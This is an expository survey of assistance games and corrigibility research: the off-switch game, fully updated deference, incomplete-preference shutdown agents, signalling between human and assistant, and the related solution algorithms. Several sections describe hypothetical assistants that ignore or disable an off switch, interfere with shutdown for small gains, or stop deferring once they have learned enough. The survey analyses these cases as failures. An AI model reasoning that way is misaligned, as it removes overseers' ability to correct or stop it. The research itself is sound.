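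In one game, the human recommends actions and the assistant decides whether to follow the advice. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one is worth 1. The hidden θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the assistant's code makes it calculate the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both values exceed 1, so the assistant takes the risky action whatever the human recommends.

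Uncertainty about θ doesn't help, because the faulty assistant prefers the risky action for both values. There is a 5% chance that the code is faulty and θ is 1, in which case the human loses 50. This reduces the expected reward by 2.5. Since the human can never earn more than 2, the game has a negative expected value however well the human plays.

Adding an off switch changes nothing if the assistant can ignore it. The faulty assistant receives the instruction to shut down and updates its belief about θ, but still concludes that it should continue. If the designers hard-code the assistant to obey, the human can recommend the safe action and switch off any assistant that doesn't take it. The reward is then 1 when the code is right and 0 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.9. But if the assistant can find a route on which nobody has a chance to press the switch, the faulty version will take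 it and the problem returns.

Carey also tried changing the rewards. If the assistant gets a large reward for shutting down, it shuts down even when it is working properly. If the rewards for shutting down and carrying on are equal, the assistant interferes with its switch when doing so brings even a small benefit, such as spare parts, and leaves it alone when interfering carries a small penalty.

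The off-switch theorem assumes that the assistant's belief is right, so Carey's example doesn't contradict it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues named errors in the model as a subject for future work. They also warned that an agent with too much confidence in its estimates would be hard to correct. But the example limits what designers can conclude from the theorem. Carey argues that the reward function, the prior and the updating rules would all have to be free of serious errors before designers could rely on the theorem instead of a working shutdown button. He prefers a system whose obedience depends on one small module that people can check.

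### Fully updated deference

Another objection applies even if the assistant's code works as its designers intended. An assistant that defers because it has more to learn will have less reason to defer as it learns. The *Problem of fully updated deference*, raised by Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization MIRI, is that an assistant may do better to learn everything it can from people first and then act without them.

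Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that cares about people's favorite color but is otherwise badly wrong about what they want. It plans to fill the universe with paperclips in that color. People trying to shut it down point out that it still doesn't know which color they like. It asks them, and once they answer "red", it no longer needs anything from them.

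The off-switch game leaves out this possibility because it gives the assistant only one way to learn about U, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge is an important limitation. Suppose that in the worked example the assistant could disable its switch, find out the true value of U by observing people, and then decide. This would be worth 3, minus any loss from observing. Deferring to a human who errs with probability e is worth 3 − 5e, so the assistant would prefer to disable the switch whenever that loss is less than 5e, or 0.5 for an error rate of 10%.

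In this example the human also gets 3, because the assistant has learned the human's real reward. Defenders of assistance games can therefore say that deference ends when it should, since someone who stops an assistant that knows what they want is making a mistake, just as the toddler would be. The danger is that an assistant could finish learning with the wrong idea of the reward and stop deferring anyway.

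In an exchange with Yudkowsky that Astral Codex Ten published, Russell argued that an AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a prior probability of zero. He expected designers to start with a weak prior, so that the AI's beliefs would converge slowly as evidence came in. Until then, the AI would act cautiously and ask permission. If the prior excluded the true reward function but included one that was 0.1% different, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible value, which is probably far more than they could achieve without help.

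Russell also applied the off-switch argument to the plan to carry on and observe. If the assistant isn't certain people would accept this plan, it should propose the plan and let them decide. If the plan is guaranteed to be harmless, he sees no problem with it.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. It can foresee that point and protect itself in the meantime. He also expects any learning rule people currently know how to write down to settle on something far from human values. A perfect rule would produce an AI that nobody needed to switch off, but it wouldn't produce one that accepts correction when the rule is wrong.

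Astral Codex Ten concludes that the crux is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. This again depends on the assumption about the prior. Russell's 0.1% argument requires the mistake to have small consequences, but even a small mistake in the code may have large ones, as when Carey's faulty assistant loses 50 because of one wrong sign.

An assistant that is only trying to maximize reward has reason to accept many corrections as long as the human knows something about U that it doesn't. This can be true even if the assistant is far more capable than the human. A parent understands the world much better than a small child but still stops doing something when the child cries in pain, and an assistant could likewise need its user to tell it what hurts. But a very capable assistant might predict most of what people would tell it, so their objections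 would change its plans less. The argument also assumes that the assistant is still aiming at the human's reward.

### More rounds and costly questions

The original game lasts one round, and asking the human carries no penalty. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) credit Freedman and Gleave (2022) with relaxing both assumptions and showing that the main results hold only if feedback carries no penalty.

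When the game has more rounds, an assistant that switches off gives up everything it might have done later. Suppose it proposes an action and the human tells it to shut down. It can conclude that this action was bad, but it may have another idea that the human would like. It would then rather stay on, do nothing for now and propose the second idea in the next round. So it disobeys the instruction to shut down, even though the human is rational and both want the same thing.

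Letting the human also answer "wait" fixes this. A rational human who sees value in a later proposal will say that instead of shutting the assistant down. An instruction to shut down then means that the assistant has nothing worthwhile left to offer, so it has no reason to stay on. However, the human now has to judge the assistant's whole future, and people will make more mistakes about this than about a single action. As the example with error rate e showed, more mistakes make deference less attractive.

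If each question reduces the reward by c, the assistant in the worked example should ask only when c is below 2, and the one booking the hotel only when c is below 0.5. Most people would want an assistant to skip some questions, because a household robot that asked permission before picking up each cup would be almost useless.

These results show that the guarantee is fragile, since reasonable changes to the rules can remove it, but the resulting failures are fairly mild. The assistant that ignores the shutdown instruction waits and asks about something else instead of going ahead with the action the human rejected. An assistant that skips a burdensome question does so because it expects the answer to make little difference. Neither case is as bad as Carey's, where the assistant carries on with the harmful action after the human objects.

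### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original game also assumes that the human knows exactly what the action is worth, but people may know what they like without knowing what an action will do. Garber and colleagues therefore gave the human and the assistant different information about the world, and found that the assistant sometimes shouldn't defer even to a perfectly rational human.

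In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The assistant has obtained some code that was written for one of the two versions, also with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

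| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code. A person with version 1.0 faces an even chance of +3 or −5, so they refuse. A person with version 2.0 faces an even chance of −1 or +5, so they agree. On average, always asking is worth 1.

The pair can do better if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. The person answers as before. The older code now runs on the older system, which earns 3 in a case where the person would have refused. The average rises to 7/4, and no other pair of policies does as well.

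If the two could tell each other everything, they would run the code only when it matched the system, and the average would be 2. The assistant therefore doesn't defer because the person lacks information, and not deferring leaves the person better off. But someone who sees an assistant act without permission may not be able to tell whether it knows something they don't or has the wrong goal.

Garber and colleagues proved that an assistant can always defer in optimal play if its observations add nothing to what the human knows, as in the original game. If the human's observations add nothing to what the assistant knows, the assistant never needs to defer. Between these extremes, having the human learn more or the assistant learn less can make the assistant defer less in optimal play, even though both changes move toward the case where it can always defer. Letting the two exchange a limited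 number of messages can also reduce deference. More information or communication never lowers the best achievable reward, so designers may have to choose between a higher reward and an assistant that defers.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) proves that an assistance-game agent will shut down when it should, provided that the agent knows what the human has observed and the human never asks for a shutdown that isn't needed.

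### Incomplete preferences and shutdown

Some researchers have recently tried to get agents to accept shutdown without relying on uncertainty about the reward. Much of this work responds to *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024), which describes the problem of designing agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Thornley proved that under some innocent-looking conditions, an agent will try to prevent the pressing if it prefers what will happen if the button stays unpressed, and will try to cause it if it prefers what will happen after a press.

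Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that these preferences can change when somebody asks the agent to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, so an agent that cares about the outcome may come to prefer being off. Thorstad credits this idea to the off-switch game. His reply assumes that the agent cares about what people want and interprets the request correctly, which Carey and Yudkowsky doubt.

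Thornley's own approach is to give the agent incomplete preferences. It has preferences only between histories of the same length, so it doesn't prefer a longer run to a shorter one, or the reverse. Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. A small bonus for one option is enough to make an indifferent agent prefer it, which is why Carey's attempt to make shutdown as rewarding as continuing was so brittle. An agent that can't rank two histories need not start preferring one when it improves slightly.

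Cullen and coauthors, including Thornley, reported in 2026 that they had trained agents to behave in this way. The agents collected coins on small grids, where they could lengthen the game by moving onto a button. The training reward encouraged them to vary the game's length at random and to collect as many coins as possible for each length. The agents came close to the best possible score on both measures.

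Thorstad objects that such an agent gives up too much. In one of his examples, the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins. The new kind presses it only about half the time, however many coins the extra steps offer. Cullen and coauthors know that their measure of usefulness differs from the total number of coins. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown otherwise, and Thorstad thinks the existing arguments that they are likely to do so need much more support.

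Benavoli and colleagues stay closer to the off-switch game, but they allow the human's preferences to be incomplete. In their version, the human first sends the assistant a set of choices, from which it learns a range of possible utility functions. A rational human always keeps control. If the human sometimes makes mistakes, the assistant will defer only if it keeps track of its uncertainty, so a model that gives a single best estimate of the human's utility is not enough.

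Chatbot developers often collect preference data by asking raters to choose the better of two answers. Raters who find the two incomparable will seem to make mistakes, and the off-switch analysis shows that apparent mistakes weaken the assistant's reason to defer. Benavoli and colleagues suggest letting raters say that they can't compare the answers, and learning several utility functions for each person when one doesn't fit.

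One proposal is to give the shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task. With ordinary utilities, a penalty of 1,000 for evading shutdown would not stop an agent that expected to gain 1,001 by doing so. Under a lexicographic ordering, the agent compares its options first by whether they obey the instruction and considers the task only to break ties, so no gain from the task can outweigh disobedience.

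Such an agent would obey even if it were certain about the reward, so it avoids the problem of fully updated deference if its designers implemented the priority correctly. But it would also obey mistaken instructions, so the self-driving car would stop if the toddler told it to.

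## Small games that can be solved exactly

The off-switch game is short enough to be solved with a formula for Δ. In longer games, the human's best action depends on how the assistant will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on how the human chooses actions, so the best pair of policies has to be worked out together. Exact methods for this exist, but they only work for games that are small or have a special structure.

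### One coordinator for two players

Cooperative games are usually very hard to solve when each player sees things the other doesn't. A player's best move may depend on everything that player has privately observed, and the other player has to allow for all the observations they might have made. General algorithms for such games can take doubly exponential time in the size of the problem. Assistance games are easier because both players see the state of the world and each other's actions. The only private information is θ, which the human learns at the start.

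This is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could reduce the game to a POMDP for an imaginary coordinator, who tells the assistant which action to take and gives the human a rule with an action for every possible θ. In a cooking game with two dishes, the rule might be "make bread if you want a sandwich, and tomatoes if you want soup". The human follows the part that applies. If the human makes tomatoes, the coordinator and the assistant both learn that the human wants soup.

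The |S|·|Θ| hidden states are manageable. The trouble is the number of choices the coordinator has at each step:

|Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ|

Suppose the human and the assistant have 5 actions each and θ has 10 possible values. The human then has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible rules for choosing an action based on θ. Pairing each rule with each of the assistant's 5 actions gives the coordinator about 49 million joint choices at every step. One more value of θ would raise this to about 244 million. Exact POMDP methods work poorly with so many actions, so in practice the reduction could solve only very small games.

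### Working out the human's move for each goal separately

Most of those 49 million choices include rules that no sensible human would follow. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows how to skip them.

The method starts with a plan for the assistant: an action to take now and a reply to each action the human might take. In the cooking game, the assistant might plan to prepare meat now, then prepare more bread if the human prepares bread, prepare more tomatoes if the human prepares tomatoes, and do nothing if the human also prepares meat.

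Once this plan is fixed, so are the assistant's replies, and a human who knows θ can calculate what each action would lead to. The best action for someone who wants soup doesn't depend on what they would do if they wanted a sandwich, so the method can find the best action for each θ separately. With 5 actions and 10 values of θ, it compares 5 actions 10 times instead of searching through 9,765,625 rules.

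A Bellman update calculates the value of a situation from the values of the situations that can follow it, working backward from the end of the game. For an assistant's plan σ that begins with the action aᴿ, the modified update is

V_σ(s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ max over aᴴ of Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) V_σ(aᴴ)(s′, θ)

The sum is over the possible next states s′, and σ(aᴴ) is the rest of the plan after the human does aᴴ. The human's choice appears only as a maximum over single actions.

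The update can choose the human's best action for each θ separately and still find the best rule, because the expected value of a plan is an average over θ and each of these choices affects only one term in that average. Malik and colleagues proved that their method still finds an optimal policy and cuts the time and memory for each step by a factor of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|.

The games are still hard to solve because a plan has to include a reply to each of the human's actions, so the number of plans grows very quickly. If the human and the assistant each have 5 actions, the assistant has 5 × 5⁵ = 15,625 two-move plans. Fisac and colleagues also point out that solving a POMDP is still PSPACE-complete in general.

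### Humans who make mistakes

The coordinator's solution is optimal only if the human always picks the best action. The modified update can drop this assumption by replacing the maximum over the human's actions with an average, weighted by the probability that the human chooses each one. These probabilities can follow almost any model of human error, as long as they depend on how good each action is after accounting for the assistant's replies.

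A noisily rational human chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value and β measures how rational the human is. Suppose one action always leads to the right dish, worth 1, and another always leads to the wrong dish, worth 0. A human with β = 1 is about 2.7 times as likely to choose the good action as the bad one, while a human with β = 5 is about 148 times as likely.

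Fisac and colleagues had solved a game with a noisily rational human a year earlier. They wanted to avoid a regress in which the assistant has beliefs about the human, the human has beliefs about those beliefs, and so on. They therefore assumed that the human can tell what the assistant believes from its behavior, and treated the human's errors about those beliefs as part of the noise. The human then picks actions partly for their effect on the assistant's belief, and the assistant accounts for this when it updates its belief by Bayes' rule.

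This definition is circular, because how likely the human is to take an action depends on how the assistant will interpret it, and that interpretation depends on how likely the action is. Fisac and colleagues worked backward from the end of the game, dividing the range of possible beliefs into a grid. At each step, they looked for a fixed point, where the human's choices and the assistant's interpretation are consistent. Malik and colleagues note that their own method, unlike this one, guarantees an optimal policy, and that it can handle larger games.

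The test was a cooking game with four recipes, in which the assistant began with no idea which one the human wanted. The pair succeeded only if they cooked the right meal. Fisac and colleagues compared their solution with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning:

| Human's rationality | Success with inverse reinforcement learning | Success with teaching |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
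| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Teaching helped little when the human was very erratic, because the lessons were then mostly noise. But a fairly noisy human (β = 2.5) who taught did about as well as a perfectly rational one who didn't teach. The humans in these experiments were simulated and behaved exactly as the assistant expected.

### Doing nothing as a signal

In a simpler version of this game, the human wants soup, but the assistant initially believes the goal is salad. Only salad needs spinach. On the second turn, the human waits instead of adding spinach. A literal assistant assumes the human acts as if the assistant already knew the recipe, so it learns too little from the wait to change its mind. A pragmatic assistant reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup. Only the pragmatic assistant finishes the right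 meal, although the human acts the same way in both cases.

Malik and colleagues found similar behavior in their solutions. In one of their games, a sandwich needs one portion of meat and two of bread, and soup needs one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. The assistant starts by preparing the meat. A human who ignores the assistant's uncertainty might prepare bread for either meal, which leaves the assistant unsure which one they want. In the optimal solution, the human prepares tomatoes if they want soup and does nothing if they want a sandwich.

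Waiting would waste a turn for a person working alone, but here the pair can still finish the sandwich on the next turn if each of them makes a portion of bread. The wait therefore causes no delay, as long as the assistant understands what it means. In games with three ingredients and various numbers of recipes, the optimal pair always made the right dish, while a pair using inverse reinforcement learning failed up to half the time.

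These signals follow from the shared reward without anyone programming them, as did the human's teaching in the 2016 paperclip game. But a person who has never seen the solution might not guess that standing still means "sandwich".

### How large the games were

In 2018, the modified update made a great difference to what a computer could solve. Malik and colleagues timed exact planning in cooking games with two ingredients, on a machine with 16 GB of memory:

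| Possible recipes | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | ran out of memory | 0.22 seconds |
| 6 | ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three recipes, the modified method was about 3,500 times as fast as the standard one. Adding ingredients slowed both methods more than adding recipes did, because extra ingredients give both players more actions. With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the modified method took five seconds.

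For larger games, Malik and colleagues added the same idea to two approximate methods. One calculates plans only for a selection of possible beliefs. After an hour on a game with five ingredients, the standard version of this method had found a plan with a value of zero. The modified version reached the maximum value with five, six and seven ingredients.

The other approximate method, POMCP, uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of actions and explores the promising ones more. The version used for assistance games also keeps a running estimate of how good each human action is for each θ, and uses it to simulate the human's choices. In games with six or seven ingredients, this version was the only one of three search methods to find a solution within 30,000 simulations. One of the solved games had about 10¹⁰ states.

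In another game, a human drives a Mars rover for part of the day, and the rover drives itself for the rest. Only the human knows how valuable each type of rock is. On a grid of 25 squares with four rocks, the standard search ran out of memory as soon as the rover could take more than one step per turn. The modified search solved the game with two steps per turn for each player, but needed up to two hours. That is too slow for a robot working beside a person, even though the game is tiny.

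### Solving a game in one round of reasoning

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac looked for games in which the assistant can learn the goal from a single action, so that it doesn't have to plan for a long period of uncertainty. Their method begins with a human who ignores the assistant and improves each player's policy in turn:

- The solitary human pursues the goal as though working alone.
- The naive assistant assumes that the human is solitary and updates its belief accordingly.
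- The teaching human predicts how the naive assistant will respond to each action, and takes this into account when choosing.
- The pragmatic assistant assumes that it is working with the teaching human.

Only the pragmatic assistant acts in the world. The others are models that it uses to interpret what the real person does.

The block game with the two Tetris shapes shows the benefit of the extra reasoning. Two blocks are already stacked, and the human and then the assistant each add one more. Shape A, like an upside-down T, needs both new blocks at the side of the stack. Shape B is an L, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correctly placed block earns +1 and each misplaced one earns −1.

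The assistant can't infer which shape the human wants from the blocks already in place. The human doesn't care where the structure stands or which way it faces, so the first block would have been the same for either shape, and the assistant placed the second block itself.

Let b be the assistant's initial belief that the goal is A. A perfectly rational solitary human always uses the side for A and uses it half the time for the L, so a block at the side gives the naive assistant this new belief in A:

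b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is an upper limit, because the same block is weaker evidence for A if the assistant expects the human to make mistakes. When b is 1/4, the new belief is 0.4, and when b is 1/3, it is 1/2.

If the human wants A but b is below 1/3, the human gets the wrong shape wherever they put their block. If they put it at the side, the assistant still thinks the L is more likely, so it completes the L by putting the last block on top. If they put it on top, the assistant is certain that the goal is the L and completes it with a block at the side.

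The same problem arises whenever all the best actions for one goal are also best for another. If the solitary human has k equally good actions for the true goal and m for the other, the ceiling is mb / (mb + k(1 − b)), which is below 1 however rational the human is. When the two goals have the same best actions, the assistant learns nothing.

### How the pragmatic assistant escapes

The teaching human's advantage comes from slight noise in the naive assistant's replies. Suppose b is 1/4 and the naive assistant is noisily rational with β = 1. If the human puts a block at the side, the assistant thinks the L is a little more likely, so it puts its block on top about 60% of the time and at the side about 40%. If the human puts a block on top, the assistant is certain of the L and puts its block at the side about 88% of the time.

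The teaching human can use these probabilities to calculate the expected reward from each move:

| Human's goal | Block at the side | Block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Shape A | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| L | 1.20 | 1.76 |

A human who wants A should still use the side. A human who wants the L would find the two moves equally good when working alone, but now has a reason to prefer the top, because the assistant is more likely to reply correctly.

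If the human always chooses the better move, a block at the side means the goal is A, and a block on top means it is the L. The pragmatic assistant therefore knows the goal after one move, whatever it believed before. If it sees a block at the side, it adds its own block there to complete A.

The signal is less clear if the human makes mistakes. When the human's β is 5, seeing a block at the side raises the pragmatic assistant's belief in A from 0.25 to about 0.86. This is well above the naive assistant's maximum of 0.4, and easily enough for the pragmatic assistant to build the right shape.

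A human who wants the L prefers the top only because the naive assistant's replies are noisy. Without the noise, the naive assistant would complete the L after either move, and the human wouldn't care which one to make. Raising the naive assistant's β from 1 to 20 reduces the human's gain from choosing the top from 0.56 to about 0.0007. A perfectly rational human would still choose the top, but a noisily rational one would need a β in the thousands to signal reliably. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac found that when b is below 1/3, the required rationality grows exponentially as the naive assistant becomes less noisy. It also grows when the naive assistant acts almost at random, because its replies then hardly depend on what the human does.

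Several codes could work, and this reasoning selects one of them. If it starts with a human acting alone, it tends to arrive at a natural code, in which people signal a shape by making a move that helps build it.

### When one round is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that their method finds an optimal pair of policies when the game meets two conditions. First, each goal must have its own signals, so that no action is best for a teaching human under two different goals. Second, signalling must not reduce the reward that the human and the assistant could get if the assistant knew θ from the start.

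The proof is short. The assistant learns the goal from the human's first action, and from then on the two play as a fully informed team. Signaling the goal this way loses no reward, so they earn as much as they would if both had known the goal from the start. No pair of policies can do better, so the players don't need further rounds of reasoning about each other.

The block game meets both conditions, since the players always place both blocks correctly and earn 2. The paperclip game doesn't, because the human has only three moves to describe a θ that could be anywhere between 0 and 1. In that game, teaching can also reduce the value of what the human makes.

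If each goal needs its own signal, the human must have at least as many actions as there are possible goals. This requirement excludes most tasks with detailed goals. For example, a person who can only place or break blocks can't describe a whole house in one move. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave for future work the case where an action narrows down the goals without identifying one.

When the conditions hold, the calculation is fast. The Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response algorithm checks them for the current state and belief, then either returns the list of signals or reports that the method doesn't apply. The number of steps is proportional to |Θ| × |Aᴴ| × |Aᴿ|. With five goals and five actions for each player, that is 125 combinations, compared with 15,625 joint choices for the coordinator.

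The experiments were calculations for the block game, without human participants. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac varied the assistant's initial belief and the assumed rationality of both players. As the human became more rational, the naive assistant's belief in A leveled off at the predicted ceiling, while the pragmatic assistant's approached certainty. This happened even when the initial belief in A was only 0.01, if the human was rational enough. The results confirm the mathematics, but they don't show whether people would choose their moves this way.

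### Correcting an assistant without switching it off

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the naive assistant incorrigible when b is below 1/3, because the human can't stop it from building the wrong shape. They call the pragmatic assistant corrigible because the human can convey and achieve either goal, whatever the assistant first believed. In *One Step to Alignment*, Lazarski (2026) describes such an assistant as "responsive to correction".

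The off-switch game concerns a different property: whether an assistant would let people stop it. The block game has no off switch, and the human corrects the assistant by helping to build. An assistant could respond perfectly to these corrections and still disable an off switch if it had one.

Both kinds of corrigibility depend on the assistant's model. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* makes this point about the off-switch result. The pragmatic assistant can be steered only toward goals on its list. If someone wanted a tower four blocks high, which is not on the list, they would put the next block on top, and the assistant would take this as proof that they wanted the L.

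Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also leave out moves that make no sense for either shape, such as placing a block far from the others. They expect an assistant that saw such a move to lose confidence in its model and usually do nothing.

### Is it safe to expect signals?

Milli and Dragan's theorem is an objection to pragmatic assistants because it shows that they are the kind more sensitive to a wrong assumption about whether the human is teaching. The block game shows how serious that mistake can be.

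Suppose that one person in four wants A, which is also what the assistant believes at the start. Each pair would build the right shape this often:

| | Naive assistant | Pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Solitary human | 75% | 62.5% |
| Teaching human | 75% | 100% |

The naive assistant always builds the L, so it satisfies the three people in four who want one. The pragmatic assistant does better if people know the code. But a solitary human who wants the L puts the next block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic assistant then builds toward A. If only one person in a hundred wanted A, the naive assistant would succeed with 99% of solitary humans and the pragmatic one with about half, because it lets one ambiguous block override a very good guess that the human wants the L.

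Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that pragmatic assistants respond more to what the human does, even when their model of the human is wrong. This gives people more control over the outcome and reduces the overconfidence that researchers have found in literal assistants. People who want A can't get it from the naive assistant whatever they do, but a person who wanted the L and got something else from the pragmatic one can put the block on top next time.

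This reply doesn't contradict Milli and Dragan's theorem, which compares average rewards, not how much control people have. The reply is most convincing when someone uses the same assistant many times and can learn how it responds, and weaker for a new user, who may have only one chance and not know that the assistant will treat an ordinary move as a signal.

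## The repeated game with changing preferences: what can be learned efficiently

Exact planning finds the best pair of policies, but it assumes that both players will follow them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied a human and an assistant who start without a plan and have to learn to understand each other by playing the same game many times. The human may want something different each time.

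Suppose that every evening the owner of a music player presses one of its unlabeled buttons, and an assistant then chooses a playlist. Both want the music to suit the owner's mood, but at first the buttons have no agreed meaning. The owner has to settle on a button for each mood, and the assistant has to learn what to play for each button.

### Measuring what the players miss

The game has T rounds. In each round, the human sees the current θ and acts. The assistant sees the action but not θ, and responds. Both then receive the same reward, a number between 0 and 1.

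Unlike the assistant in the 2016 definition, this one also sees the reward, so it can learn by trial and error. It doesn't find out what its other responses would have earned, but the human, who knows θ, can work this out.

A human policy πᴴ now gives an action for each θ, and an assistant policy πᴿ gives a response to each human action. Assistance regret compares what the players earned with what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned on the same sequence of preferences:

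Regret = α · max Σₜ r(πᴴ, πᴿ; θₜ) − Σₜ r(πₜᴴ, πₜᴿ; θₜ)

The maximum is over all pairs of policies, and the second sum uses the policies that the players followed in each round. The number α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the best pair's reward that the players have to earn, so with α = 0.5 they have to earn half as much as the best pair. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round shrinks toward zero.

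### From 30 billion policies to 25 pairs

Trying every pair of policies is impractical even in a small game. With 10 possible preferences and 5 actions for each player, there are 5¹⁰ human policies and 5⁵ assistant policies, which makes 5¹⁵ pairs, or about 30 billion.

As in exact planning, the human's best action for each θ is easy to find once the assistant's policy is known. That policy is just a set of action pairs, one for each human action, such as "button 1, jazz", and the human uses the best pair for the current θ. The value of a set S is therefore

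V_θ(S) = max r(aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), over the pairs (aᴴ, aᴿ) in S.

This leaves only the set to choose. The example has 3,125 possible sets, but a game with 20 actions per player has about 10²⁶, so checking them all soon becomes impossible too. The sets are built from far fewer pairs, 25 in the example and 400 in the larger game.

Adding pairs to a set also has diminishing returns. Suppose the owner has ten moods. Playlist A suits moods 1 to 6, B suits 5 to 8, and C suits 7 to 10. If no button works yet, adding one for B satisfies four moods. If there is already a button for A, adding one for B satisfies only two more. If there are buttons for A and C, adding one for B satisfies no more. Functions with this property are called submodular, and fast algorithms can approximately maximize them.

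Ananthakrishnan and colleagues adapted an algorithm that first assigns each button a mixture of playlists, because small improvements to a mixture are easy to calculate. It then picks one playlist for each button at random, in proportion to the mixture, which loses some value. Suppose there are five buttons, and each gives a weight of one fifth to a playlist that suits a certain mood. The weights add up to one, so the algorithm treats that mood as fully satisfied. But when it picks the playlists independently, the chance that at least one button suits the mood is only 1 − (4/5)⁵, or about 67%. With more buttons, the chance falls toward 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, but never below it. The algorithm can therefore guarantee 63% of the best possible reward, minus a regret that becomes negligible per round.

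### Why no fast algorithm can promise more

If the owner has a large music library and only a few buttons, choosing the best playlists for the buttons is a maximum coverage problem, which means choosing k of many overlapping sets so that together they cover as much as possible. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that it is NP-hard to distinguish cases where some k sets cover everything from cases where no k sets cover more than about 63%.

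Ananthakrishnan and colleagues used this to derive a limit on learning. Suppose an efficient algorithm could guarantee more than 63% in every assistance game, while keeping regret manageable as the game grew. Someone could run it on a coverage problem disguised as a music player. If a perfect choice of playlists existed, the algorithm would probably find one that satisfied more than 63% of the moods, so the result would show which kind of case it was. This would mean that RP = NP, or roughly that fast randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

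The limit applies even if one planner controls both players, so better communication can't remove it. But it is a worst-case limit, so an algorithm may do much better than 63% in a particular game.

### A steady human and a quick assistant

When the players learn separately, the human privately runs the joint planner's algorithm and follows the human half of its plan. The assistant can't see these calculations. If the plan changes, a button that used to mean jazz may now mean something else, and the assistant has to relearn what the button means.

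Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that the players' regret is at most the joint planner's regret, plus the reward lost while the assistant relearns, plus a small extra term. The human should therefore change policy rarely, and the assistant should adapt quickly when the policy changes. The human's algorithm tends to keep its current mixture and reuses the same random numbers when picking playlists, so the same mixture always produces the same code. The assistant keeps a separate learner for each human action and updates only the one for the action it has just seen.

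Over T rounds, the human changes policy about √T times, ignoring factors that depend on the number of actions and on logarithms of T. The assistant's loss from keeping up with p changes grows as √(pT), so √T changes give a total loss of T^(3/4). For 10,000 rounds, the total loss is 1,000, or an average of 0.1 per round.

The regret falls to about √T, or 0.01 per round in the same example, if the players agree beforehand on a way to announce changes. The human plays a secret sequence of actions that means "new policy", then spells out the policy that the assistant should use. With five actions each and a million rounds, the announcement takes 18 actions and spelling out the policy takes 5. The chance that the secret sequence ever appears by accident is at most one in a million. No algorithm can improve on √T by more than logarithmic factors.

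These figures omit large factors. With five actions each, and taking the bound's unstated constant as 1, the T^(3/4) bound gives no guarantee until the players have played about two trillion rounds. With the shared code, they need about 260 million. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say the dependence on the number of actions may be loose, and real learning could be much faster, but they ran no experiments.

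Ordinary people won't run the human's algorithm, which would have them take 23 actions to announce a new code. The assistant's algorithm could still learn good responses to a person whose habits change slowly, but it isn't guaranteed to learn much about θ from those habits. The result also covers only tasks that end after one action and one response. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave longer tasks with a fixed goal, such as building a house, as an open problem.

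### Do people have a reward function at all?

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes current methods of training language models on human preferences because they treat those preferences as uniform and static. The repeated game allows preferences to change, but it still assumes that in every round some θ assigns a number to each outcome.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and sometimes can't form one. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. A reward function would have to rank the two options, but the person may be unable to.

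*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) directs this objection at assistance games, which represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether the person has one. Spizzirri argues that frequent updates don't solve this because they replace "one dead snapshot with a fresher dead snapshot". The meaning of a value may also change as people use the system. For example, an assistant that always asks for consent might win so much trust that users agree to things they would otherwise have refused, and collecting more data about what they agree to would not reveal the problem.

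One reply is to model the person as having several utility functions at once, perhaps one for freedom and one for security, as Benavoli and colleagues did in their version of the off-switch game. Their assistant ranks one option above another only when the person's utilities don't conflict over them. A rational person still keeps control, so the main safety result doesn't need a single reward function.

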